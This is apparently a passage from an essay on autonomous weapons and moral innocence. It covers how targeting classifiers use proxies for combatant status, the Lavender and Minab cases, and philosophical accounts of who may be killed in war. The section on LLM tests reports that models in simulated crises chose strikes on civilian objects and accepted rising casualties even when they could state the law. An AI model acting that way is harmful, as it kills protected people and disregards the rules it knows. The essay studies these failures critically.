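Engineers might reply that they can test the weapon without understanding it. By a standard rule of thumb, if a system gets 3,000 independent test cases right in a row, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Armies rarely have evidence this good about individual soldiers. But the estimate holds only if the test cases resemble those the weapon will encounter and are labeled correctly.

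### What the labels record

A classifier's score measures how often it agrees with its labels, so the score's meaning depends on how people assigned those labels. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) uses KIIT-MiTA, a public collection of drone images with boxes marking objects from seven classes, including "tank", "vehicle" and "soldier". A labeler can fairly safely identify a tank by its appearance, but can't check whether a small figure in an aerial photograph has enlisted, and presumably goes by the person's clothes and what they are carrying.

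If people label the training data by appearance, "soldier" in the data means "looks like a soldier". A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would repeat the labellers' errors, and its test score would not reveal them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people labelled "combatant" are herders with rifles. A classifier that matches every label scores 100%, but a weapon using it would shoot herders. A classifier that somehow told the herders apart from combatants would score lower.

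Even a correct "soldier" label wouldn't be enough, because some soldiers, such as medics and those who have just been knocked unconscious, may not be attacked. To learn the right category, the classifier would need images labelled "may be attacked at this moment" by someone who knew the facts and the law. People would disagree about some of the labels, as they did about the spotter and the man who repairs an enemy jeep, but those images would still need a label. People would therefore still have to make thousands of moral judgments, one image at a time and probably in a hurry.

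An army could improve its labels by going back to old footage and labelling each person according to what it learned later from prisoners, captured documents or its own investigations. This would remove many of the labeller's guesses, but the classifier would still be limited by what the sensors record. For example, 100 men might each cross a field with a rifle on his back and look exactly alike to every sensor the weapon has. If later inquiries show that 70 were fighters and 30 were herders, the best possible classifier would give each man a 0.70 probability of being a fighter. More training can't improve on that, because nothing in the data distinguishes the fighters from the herders. Some of the difference lies in what they did last week or whose orders they take. To learn that, the army has to collect other kinds of information, such as phone records or weeks of surveillance. Armies have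 done this, with results described below.

Researchers sometimes avoid the issue of status. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) examined how well publicly available models and datasets can handle a military task. It tested the models on new images that included small and partly hidden objects, both before and after further training on civilian drone footage. It scored them on two classes, "person" and "vehicle", the second of which included cars, buses and tanks. These classes are sensible for testing whether a system can find objects, but a weapon using a system with a perfect score would still be unable to tell a tank from a bus.

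### When conditions change

A classifier also depends on the conditions in which its training examples were collected. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) criticise the KIIT-MiTA dataset for leaving out many real-world conditions, and they work on thermal images and night scenes to fill the gap. More data can fix such omissions once somebody notices them. It is harder to collect examples of uniforms and tactics that an enemy has yet to adopt in response to the weapon.

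A change in the base rate is less visible. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and the only useful feature it finds is whether a person is armed. Suppose also that, as in the invented town, 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians in the images are armed. Nine out of ten armed people in the training data are then fighters, so the classifier gives an armed person a certainty of 0.90, which is accurate for that data. It would still show 0.90 in the town, where only 2% of adults are fighters and the true chance that an armed adult is a fighter is 15.5%.

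Engineers can correct for this with the same sum in odds as before if they know the new base rate. In a war, though, people often don't know how many fighters are in a town, and the number changes. When the fighting moves on, the fighters leave and families come back. A weapon that was nearly always right about the people it flagged could be mostly wrong a month later, on the same streets with the same camera and threshold.

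### Tests of models that can read the law

Unlike the classifiers Schieman had in mind, some of the newest systems are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They can quote Article 41 and discuss how it applies to a case, which seems to supply the explicit representation of the law that he said was missing. Researchers have recently tested how well such models recognise targets and follow the law of war.

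*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 13 models that handle both pictures and text. On one set of images, GPT-4o scored between 58% and 63%, depending on how the researchers asked the question, while an older baseline model scored below 11%. These models are all now well out of date, so the scores are better evidence of how fast the field was moving than of what a new weapon could do. The test also measured whether models could recognise targets in a scene, not whether anyone could lawfully attack them.

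In a larger test, *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models comply with the law itself. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries and places with neutral descriptions, and had military law experts annotate each one. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites, and military targets placed beside protected buildings. About 77% come from civil wars or insurgencies, in which fighters are hardest to identify. Nine models had to recommend a course of action, and the researchers measured how often the recommendations complied with a legal limit when one applied.

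Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, complied 31% of the time. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations. Removing or contradicting some of the information in the scenario made their decisions worse, and so did compressing the models to run on cheaper hardware. Li and colleagues included small and compressed models because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only what fits on board. Small models improve quickly, so their gap with larger models may not last.

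A compliance rate of 92% is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it still means about one violation in every 12 or 13 opportunities. Even a rate of 100% would be limited evidence that a weapon could recognize whom to spare, because the model receives each scenario as text in which someone has already described the people and buildings involved. If the description mentions a human shield, the model doesn't have to work out from a grainy image that the man at the window is there against his will. The ethical governor's simulations also left out this step, since they began after the drone had identified the enemy.

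*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports a more worrying kind of failure. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions from a catalogue over several turns. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average simulated casualty value of their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

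Poor recognition can't explain much of this, because the models selected civilian targets from a list when other actions were available. The models are also old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. Still, a model that can explain the rule of distinction may not act on it, and a test of its legal knowledge would miss the problem. Schieman's worry about which rule is guiding the machine applies here in a new form, because the model may contain the right rule as text without that rule controlling what the machine does.

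### Signature strikes

Armies have already used data to choose people to kill, though humans approved the attacks. These cases show how well signs and labels have stood in for a person's status in real attacks, but they aren't evidence about autonomous weapons themselves.

Article 36 sets out two objections to American signature strikes. The first is that the categories behind the strikes fit the legal definitions badly, which is a complaint about proxy errors. The second is that there wasn't enough evidence that the people attacked had the characteristics or behaved in the way that was supposed to justify the strike. That is a failure of sensing in a broad sense, so better surveillance would help with it, but it wouldn't improve the categories.

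According to the note, characteristics such as a person's sex are especially hard to justify as grounds for treating people differently, because people can't easily change them. A 25-year-old male civilian can't change his age or sex the way a fighter can take off his insignia.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system came closer to the kind of learned classifier described above. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of it, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and used AI to generate targets. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the program was trained to identify militants of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it picked out 37,000 potential targets.

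The officers reported that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation as saying that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists, though according to Nover it did not deny that Lavender existed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. The investigation also reported that people authorised the bombings, but its sources said they usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure he was male. That check can catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man, and the program is more likely to mark a man by mistake if most militants are men.

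The 10% figure may also understate the problem, depending on what counted as an error. If an error meant marking someone who wasn't a militant at all, the program was being checked only on whether the people it marked were members. But under the Red Cross guidance, a member of an armed group is a target at all times only if he has a continuous combat function. Hamas also ran a government, with clerks and accountants. If the program counted people like them as members, it would have marked civilians even with perfect accuracy, and those cases would not have been recorded as errors.

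Critics also worry that the people who approve targets will trust the system too readily, a tendency called automation bias, and defer to its recommendations until their control means little (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025, *Programmed to Obey*). Someone with twenty seconds to approve a target would have little time to do anything else. If approvers do defer, their approval of each strike would do little to correct either a sensing error or a proxy error.

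### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media, for example, gave a different count of 182 dead. American officials have told reporters that US forces were involved. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, so what follows comes largely from unnamed officials.

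The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By the time of the strike, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that some analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

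The planners at Minab relied on a database label that had been correct before the building became a school, so the mistake didn't require a camera to confuse a school with a barracks. This makes Minab an extreme case of changed conditions. It wasn't a failure of an autonomous weapon, since the target was chosen before launch, and it concerned a building rather than a person. But a weapon that takes its targets or training examples from such a database would repeat the same mistake.

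Press accounts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. Officials cited by Bloomberg listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence and too little time. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former officials and others familiar with the campaign blame people instead. They say the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it had already identified. Albergotti adds that software comparing old and new satellite images, or just an internet search, might have prevented the strike.

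Both accounts could be partly right. An outdated entry could have come from human analysts and then passed quickly through a system that let planners handle many more targets than before. In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help.

In both accounts, people approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the targeting software, so if the sources are right, people overrode a system that had flagged the weakness in its own data.

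Since then, the US military command for the region has tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes a proposal to automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review. This may be the most promising use of machine learning in targeting, because a program that can only stop attacks doesn't need a sign that guarantees a target is legitimate. If it mistakes a barracks for a school, the army loses some time or a target. But planners may come to treat a target that passes the check as proven, even though the program only found no school on the map.

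Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and he thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. These checks also help train classifiers, because finding out who the dead were is one of the few ways to get correct labels. If an army records everyone it kills as a combatant and trains a program on those records, the program will learn to misclassify civilians in the same way.

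## Is a person's legal status itself only a stand-in for innocence?

So far, the right answers about the herder, the medic and the sleeping rifleman have come from the law of armed conflict. Suppose an autonomous weapon got every such case right and attacked only people whom that law allows it to attack.

Philosophers disagree about what innocence is. On some accounts, the legal category "combatant" is itself a stand-in for a moral condition, much as "is holding a rifle" is a stand-in for "combatant". If those accounts are right, a weapon that applied the legal category perfectly would still kill innocent people.

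### Three accounts of innocence

The simplest account of innocence follows the law and counts everyone as innocent except combatants and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this the inherited legal view and note that it applies whichever side a combatant fights for. On this view, even some people who never go near the fighting are not innocent. According to *Questioning Civilian Immunity*, for example, military lawyers are lawful targets.

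Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, defends the traditional reading of "innocent" as harmless rather than guiltless. On his view, you may kill a morally pure conscript who is driving a tank towards you, but not a wicked hairdresser in an enemy city who supports his government's evil policies. This view rests on the principle that hostility towards a person must respond to something about them that makes it appropriate. An enemy soldier is a threat because he is using weapons, not because he needs to eat. People who supply his weapons therefore contribute to the threat, while farmers who feed him serve a need he would have anyway.

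Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, draws a similar line between arms factories, which an army may attack, and people who grow crops or make clothes. But she adds that people are non-innocent only if they are engaged in "an objectively unjust proceeding" that whoever attacks them has the right to make his concern, most commonly an unjust attack on him. A man fighting off an unjust invasion is doing nothing unjust, so on her wording the invaders have no right to kill him, although he is certainly a threat to them.

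McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, goes further and makes moral responsibility decisive. He argues for this with a science-fiction case. A villain kidnaps a woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down and kill you. She poses an unjust threat, but she has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed, so McMahan thinks you may no more kill her than you may kill a bystander. (He admits that this is contrary to common sense.)

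Now suppose the villain has had an accident and is on a respirator, unable to call her off. You can escape only by shooting her or by using his respirator's battery to start a car. He no longer threatens anyone. Still, if one of them has to die, McMahan thinks it should be the villain, because he is responsible for putting you in a position where someone must.

McMahan concludes that a person can be liable to be killed without posing a threat, and that even posing an unjust threat doesn't always make someone liable. He bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, or for some other wrong that gives the opposing side a just cause. Responsibility in his sense doesn't require blame. A soldier whose government lied to him may have a complete excuse for fighting in an unjust war, but he still chose to fight, so he bears some responsibility. Only a person with no capacity for moral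 agency bears no responsibility.

*The Morality and Law of War* explains that philosophers who share this general approach combine responsibility, contribution and unjustified harm in different ways, and that how many people they consider liable depends on how much of each they require.

### Four people, three verdicts

Suppose a country invades its neighbour without a just cause. The table shows whether the opposing side may target each of four people. One is a conscript defending the neighbour. The other three are on the invaders' side: a civilian who fills shells in a factory, a civilian broadcaster who spent months calling for the invasion, and a ten-year-old boy with a rifle, whom recruiters took from his village.

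| Person | Legal status | Threat (Nagel) | Moral liability (McMahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript defending his country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Munitions worker | No, though the factory is a lawful target | Yes, at least while at work | In principle, but rarely to lethal force |
| Propagandist | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Child soldier | Yes | Yes, while fighting | No, if he is too young to be a responsible agent |

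The conscript is the most important case for an autonomous weapon because armies contain so many people like him. The Open University's *The doctrine of the moral equality of combatants*, an extract from McMahan's work, asks whether you would lose your right not to be attacked by a malicious person just by trying to defend yourself against him. Nearly everyone would say no. If the same is true in war, the invaders kill innocent people even when they hit only military targets. If a perfect weapon killed 100 of the defenders, all of them would be lawful targets, but they would also be innocent on McMahan's account.

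The case of the munitions worker shows that the law is sometimes the stricter standard. Nagel's reasoning allows attacks on her because she helps arm the soldiers, while the law forbids targeting her, even when she is inside a building that the enemy may bomb. McMahan thinks many civilians bear some responsibility for an unjust war, but usually so little that attacking them would be disproportionate. Proportionality traditionally compares the harm that defensive force would do with the gravity of the threat, and McMahan also considers how responsible the target is. He also points out that most civilians contribute very little to a war, so killing them would do little to stop it.

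The broadcaster's legal status depends on his employer. The Red Cross guidance treats propaganda as indirect support for a war, so he keeps his protection as a civilian. If the army commissioned him as a press officer, he would be a lawful target even if he read out the same words. For Nagel, he is probably closer to the hairdresser than to the shell-filler, though his broadcasts do more than a private opinion. McMahan would ask how much responsibility he bears for starting or sustaining the war. McMahan's example is the 1954 coup in Guatemala, which executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise. He considers the executives at least as responsible as the soldiers who carried it out, and thinks it would have been permissible to attack them if that would have prevented the coup as well as attacking the soldiers. A broadcaster whose speeches brought about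 an invasion might be in a similar position, though killing him once the invasion had begun might achieve nothing.

The boy's legal status also differs from his moral status, but in a different way. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I requires states to keep children under 15 out of the fighting, but a child who fights anyway becomes a lawful target. On McMahan's account, a child who lacks the capacity for autonomous deliberation would be in the same position as the woman with the implant. An older child with partial capacity might be liable, but to a lesser degree. The adults are easier to judge. Simpson and Müller discuss the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, and hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out.

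A designer could program the weapon to spare anyone who looks like a child, including some older teenagers. But an army facing such a weapon would have a new reason to recruit children.

### Which account could a visible sign match?

The legal account is the easiest of the three to match with a sign, because armies issue uniforms partly to show who belongs to them. Uniforms still fail in the cases already described, such as medics and the unconscious. States could fix some of these failures by agreeing to mark army membership more clearly, since membership is something people create.

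Conduct is a better sign of a threat, because firing a machine gun at someone is both a physical event and what makes the gunner dangerous. But a test based on conduct would miss people who contribute to the fighting from a distance, such as a worker who fills shells.

Nothing visible on a person's body shows moral liability. An invader and a defender can carry the same model of rifle and fire it in the same way. They differ in whether their side has a just cause, which is a fact about the war.

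McMahan thinks virtually all soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are liable to be killed, because virtually all of them are responsible agents, and that their opponents should presume so. An enemy uniform is therefore a fairly good sign of liability if the army using the weapon has a just cause, and a fairly good sign of innocence if it doesn't. If both armies used identical weapons, one army's would mostly kill people who were liable and the other's would mostly kill people who weren't. Better sensors or programming wouldn't change this. People have to judge whether the war is just before they send the weapon, and they judge badly, since McMahan observes that most soldiers on both sides believe their cause is just.

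Even an army with a just cause would have to consider degrees of responsibility. In the 1991 war over Kuwait, according to McMahan, the Iraqi Republican Guard was a well-paid volunteer force loyal to the regime, while many other Iraqi soldiers were conscripts whom the government had forced into the desert by threatening their families. He thinks coalition troops may have had a duty to accept greater risks to reduce the harm to conscripts. A weapon that could read unit badges might apply a rough version of this distinction. Like the troops, it couldn't identify a reluctant guardsman or an enthusiastic conscript.

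Simpson and Müller stay neutral between the accounts. They use the line between combatants and non-combatants for simplicity, and say that readers who prefer another criterion can readily adapt the argument. This works for their argument because it concerns how much risk a weapon may impose on people who aren't liable. A programmer can't switch criteria so readily, since a weapon can be programmed to detect uniforms, but moral liability has no comparable physical sign.

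### If soldiers on both sides are moral equals

In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a soldier says before the battle of Agincourt that if the King's cause is wrong, obedience to him "wipes the crime of it out of us". Michael Walzer defended a modern version of this view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that combatants on both sides are moral equals with "an equal right to kill", whether or not their war is just. In his view, soldiers who bear arms effectively become a danger to others and so lose their own right not to be attacked. They aren't responsible for the war, because states raise armies by coercion and persuasion, and fighting becomes a legal obligation and a patriotic duty.

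If Walzer is right, the defending conscript and the invader who shoots at him have the same moral standing. Each is a legitimate target largely because of his role, which his uniform displays. The uniform is then much closer to what the principle of discrimination is about, and a weapon that recognised lawful targets perfectly would also come close to identifying the people whom soldiers may morally kill.

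McMahan's main objection uses one of Walzer's examples. A bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. Walzer says the robber can't claim self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thinks soldiers are different because they act under necessity, whereas nobody had to rob the bank. McMahan replies that coercion and deception are at best excuses. They may show that we shouldn't blame or punish a soldier, but they don't show that he was permitted to kill.

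McMahan also describes a surprise attack on a peaceful country whose soldiers are still in their barracks, threatening nobody. If posing a threat is what makes soldiers legitimate targets, the invaders do wrong by shooting these soldiers in their barracks, but not by shooting them once they start to defend themselves. It is hard to believe that trying to resist could make it permissible to kill them.

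A contract might provide a better basis for moral equality. Some members of Skerker's group believe that the equality of combatants is morally correct, not just legally convenient. They suggest thinking of volunteers as agreeing to rules that give both sides the same permissions and the same liability to attack. A volunteer's uniform would then show that he had done something to make himself a target. But they leave the argument about conscripts for another work, so this one doesn't cover the man in the first row of the table, who never volunteered.

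### If immunity rests partly on convention

In a 1975 article, George Mavrodes proposed another way to bring legal status closer to morality. According to the Social Science Library, he argued that the immunity of noncombatants is part of a convention rather than an independent moral rule, and that this convention gives countries a morally better alternative to war without such limits.

Traffic rules work in a similar way. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it is wrong where everyone else has agreed to drive on the right. In principle, countries could save even more lives by settling their disputes through single combat between two champions. But a country that sent one champion while its enemy sent an army would lose, so no country has to follow the better convention alone.

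On this view, civilian status is more than an imperfect sign of moral innocence, because the convention that defines it gives people a moral reason to respect it. Physical signs can also be part of such a convention. If states agreed that their weapons would attack only people wearing certain markings, the markings would acquire some moral importance of their own. But the agreement would be worth respecting only if it reduced the harm of war.

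McMahan accepts part of this. He distinguishes the "deep" morality of war from the laws of war, which are conventions meant to make war less savage, and he thinks the laws must treat both sides alike. No court could give a fair trial to every soldier in a defeated army. The winners would be tempted to pass off revenge as punishment, and soldiers who expected punishment would be less willing to surrender. He also wants to keep the ban on attacking civilians, even though his theory implies that a few of them are liable to attack. *The Morality and Law of War* finds that most critics of moral equality reach quite conservative conclusions about practice.

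According to Burri's (2022) *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?*, Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman regard the accepted laws of war between states as a morally binding contract that replaces the kind of morality McMahan describes.

The disagreement matters most for the defending conscript. A convention can protect someone who would otherwise be a legitimate target, because armies can agree to hold their fire. It is much harder to see how a convention could take away an innocent person's right not to be killed, unless he accepted it or benefits from it enough to be bound by it. The conscript may well benefit, since the same rules protect his family and would protect him if he surrendered, but it is doubtful that this is enough to make it permissible for an invader to shoot him.

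### Do the reasons for the law extend to machines?

In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) argues that the legal standard is the wrong one for judging autonomous weapons, even if they could meet it perfectly. In her example, Russian soldiers in Ukraine have the same legal permission to use force as the Ukrainians defending their country. The Russian soldiers may also legally kill civilians as a side effect of an attack if the harm is proportionate to the expected military advantage, even though that advantage serves an unjust invasion. An army could therefore obey the law completely and still commit "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale".

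She doesn't think the law should stop giving soldiers these permissions. It is often hard to be certain which side has a just cause, and practically impossible in battle to tell which individuals have kept their right not to be harmed. Some soldiers fight under duress or because someone has deceived them, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.

Eggert's central claim is that these reasons apply to humans but not to robots. A robot doesn't experience the battlefield or struggle to do the right thing while frightened and confused. It can't be innocent or culpable, so there is no point in making allowances for it. Eggert anticipates the reply that a weapon is only a tool, used by people who may be honestly mistaken about their cause. She answers that justifying a law that lets human combatants kill innocent people would not by itself justify automating such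 killing.

Her argument is stronger for some of these reasons than for others. A machine has no life to defend, so forbidding self-defence is much less unfair, though an army may send the machine to protect its own troops. The people who launch the weapon may still be as uncertain as any soldier about whether the war is just. Uncertainty about individuals also remains, since the weapon's sensors can't detect moral liability.

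The obvious reply to Eggert is that soldiers can't see moral liability either. McMahan agrees that it is normally impossible to know how responsible any particular enemy soldier is. A law-abiding invader would shoot the defending conscript, as the perfect weapon would, because both rely on the conscript's legal status. By this standard the weapon is no worse than the soldier, except that a soldier who has doubts can choose to hold his fire.

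The reply answers anyone who objects to the weapon only because it uses a stand-in for innocence, but it also makes the law look less like a moral standard. If McMahan is right, "combatant" is a good legal category because people can apply it in battle and both sides can accept it, but that doesn't show that everyone in the category may morally be killed. An army that defends its weapon by saying it attacks only lawful targets has therefore answered the charge of illegality without showing that the weapon spares the innocent.

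The reply doesn't answer a narrower version of Eggert's argument either. We accept a crude test from an infantryman partly because he has seconds to decide and may die if he hesitates. The people who program and deploy an autonomous weapon may have months, and they are usually somewhere safe. They may still have good reasons to use the same test, but they can't justify it by the time pressure and danger he faces.

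Eggert considers subjecting autonomous weapons to stricter laws that would let them harm only people who are "overwhelmingly likely" to be morally liable. She concedes that this seems impossible to put into practice. The proposal also faces a difficulty on McMahan's account, because the likelihood would depend mainly on which side's cause was just. Each government would claim that its own was, and both would keep using the weapons against the same kinds of people as before.

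She also suggests giving human rights law a larger role in war, allowing autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal force against people, or banning them from targeting people and letting them attack only physical property. The last option would suit the sensors, which can identify a particular type of ship far more reliably than they can identify a legitimate human target, and innocence doesn't apply to ships. But ships and tanks usually have crews, so this option avoids the problem only when the weapon attacks something with nobody inside, such as an enemy drone.

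## Would a proxy that was never wrong satisfy the moral rule?

Suppose engineers found a physical sign so good that a weapon using it never selected an innocent person, on whichever account of innocence is correct. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong to send such a weapon to kill people. They object to how the weapon selects its targets, or to what its users do by sending it, so even a perfect sign wouldn't satisfy them.

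### Complying with a rule and following it

In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even a child he could easily cheat, because honesty is good for business. He complies with the rule against cheating but doesn't follow it, since he acts for profit.

Schieman draws a similar distinction for weapons. On the account he takes from Boghossian, someone follows a rule only if three things are true:

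- He accepts the rule.
- He acts in ways that conform to it.
- His acceptance of the rule explains what he does and makes it rational.

These conditions exclude following a rule by accident. Suppose a sniper shoots a man he believes is a shepherd, and the man turns out to be an enemy fighter in disguise. The sniper has hit a legitimate target, but nobody would say he had followed the rule against killing innocent people.

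Suppose a girl carrying a bucket walks past the weapon, and it doesn't fire. Its behaviour conforms to the rule, but the weapon doesn't accept that rule or any other. It held its fire because she had no rifle, not because she was innocent. Schieman thinks soldiers achieve something here that machines so far have not, since even soldiers who break the law usually understand what it required of them.

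The girl has little reason to care about this difference. The principle of discrimination is a prohibition, and people can satisfy a prohibition without thinking about it, as most of us do with the rule against poisoning wells. If the weapon never selects an innocent person, its users don't break the principle by sending it. (A user who expected it to kill civilians would be in the sniper's position.) Anyone who objects to a perfect proxy therefore has to appeal to a further requirement about how or why *legitimate* targets may be killed.

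If "never wrong" means only that the sign never fails in one valley over one summer, following the moral rule still has a practical advantage over merely complying with it. When conditions change, a soldier who follows the rule can look for another sign, while a weapon that merely complies will keep using the old one. This advantage would disappear only if the sign couldn't fail anywhere.

In the meantime, people can follow the moral rule themselves. Someone who fences off a well to keep children from falling in is following a rule about protecting children, although the fence is not. Similarly, a designer can meet all three of Boghossian's conditions by accepting the principle of discrimination, choosing a sign because only legitimate targets show it, and switching the weapon off when that stops being true. A designer who cared only about avoiding prosecution could build an identical weapon,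 but would be more like the shopkeeper.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who also argue that nobody can write moral judgment out as rules, have a second objection that applies even to a machine whose decisions are as good as a person's. They distinguish empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, from practical mistakes, such as reacting too late, and from genuine moral mistakes, which are errors in weighing the facts. They accept that machines may come to make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), John Danaher calls this kind of success "moral conformism". Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that conforming isn't enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

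1. Whoever decides to kill a person in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or the ability to take a fact as a reason.
3. An autonomous weapon has neither.
4. So when it decides to kill someone, it doesn't act for the right reasons.
5. So there is a moral objection to deploying it.

The just war tradition supports step 1, since it requires states to have the right intention when they go to war. Christian writers such as Augustine also cared about the state of a soldier's will when he used violence. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend the requirement to each decision to kill. Dombrovszki notes that this goes beyond the traditional theory.

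Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use two imaginary soldiers to get from step 4 to step 5. The first is a racist who longs to murder people of a certain ethnicity but knows he wouldn't get away with it. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills scores of enemy soldiers out of hatred, while keeping to the rules on discrimination and proportionality. They think that an army with a choice would have a strong moral reason to send someone else, even if the results would be the same.

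An autonomous weapon feels no hatred, so their second example, a sociopathic soldier, is a closer match. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never treats the harm an act would do as a reason against it. He joins the military, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills very effectively within the rules. They argue that if deploying him is troubling, deploying an autonomous weapon should be just as troubling. They know that some sociopaths get into real armies, but they distinguish foreseeing that a few will get in from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

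Some of the unease about the sociopath probably comes from doubt that he can be trusted. In the story he always keeps to the rules, but a real commander would worry about what he might do when nobody was watching. A proxy that was never wrong would remove that worry. He would still seem to lack a response to killing that a person ought to have, and that may well be right. But his indifference is a fault because he is a person, and nobody thinks a torpedo is at fault for being indifferent. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would reject the comparison because an autonomous weapon does a soldier's job: "its purpose is precisely to make decisions about who should live or die".

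Two of the three later conceded, with Skerker, that the objection "cuts both ways", because a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Skerker and colleagues write that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, likewise prefers such weapons to regular troops. He points out that sending machines would preserve human life, an advantage they would have even over ideal troops who always acted for the right reasons. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the original argument as unsound.

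Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who defend the argument, say that a weapon's failure to act for the right reasons always counts against deploying it, but that other considerations could outweigh this, for example if the weapon made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They imagine a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. It would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to ordinary mines, because it would choose whom to kill. But it would also be a moral improvement, since ordinary mines kill indiscriminately.

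That is a sensible position, though it makes the objection less distinctive. Dombrovszki argues that the objection also applies to driverless cars, because they may have to decide whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can answer that the safety of driverless cars outweighs the objection, but a defender of a never-wrong weapon could give the same answer.

### Respect for the person in the sights

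Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an attacker owes the person he attacks. In *Robots and respect*, he grants that machines might one day identify legitimate targets more reliably than people do in some settings, such as attacks on ships. He intends his objection to hold however reliable the machines become.

Sparrow starts from Nagel's requirement that whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". Killing an enemy can meet this requirement if the killer acknowledges him as a person, for instance by taking seriously the possibility that he has a right not to be attacked. Sparrow says this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack. He finds it profoundly disrespectful that, in some fundamental sense, nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

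Sparrow then raises a doubt about his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it may make just as much sense to regard it as a tool that the officer who launched it uses to kill people. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 km away probably doesn't know who will die. When a soldier lays a mine, whom it will kill may not even be settled yet. If an attacker can show the necessary respect while using these weapons, it is hard to see why he couldn't do so with an autonomous one. Jenkins and Purves, in a reply also titled *Robots and respect*, conclude that the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

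Sparrow doesn't think the comparison settles the matter, because it might only make people more uneasy about mines. He also observes that the more advocates praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that the machine merely transmits an officer's intention.

If the weapon is only a tool, Sparrow appeals to convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the enemy no suffering but is wrong because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared social understandings. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes this to show that most people already think such killing treats the victims like vermin. On this version of the argument, the officer does have a relationship with the people the weapon kills, but it is a disrespectful one.

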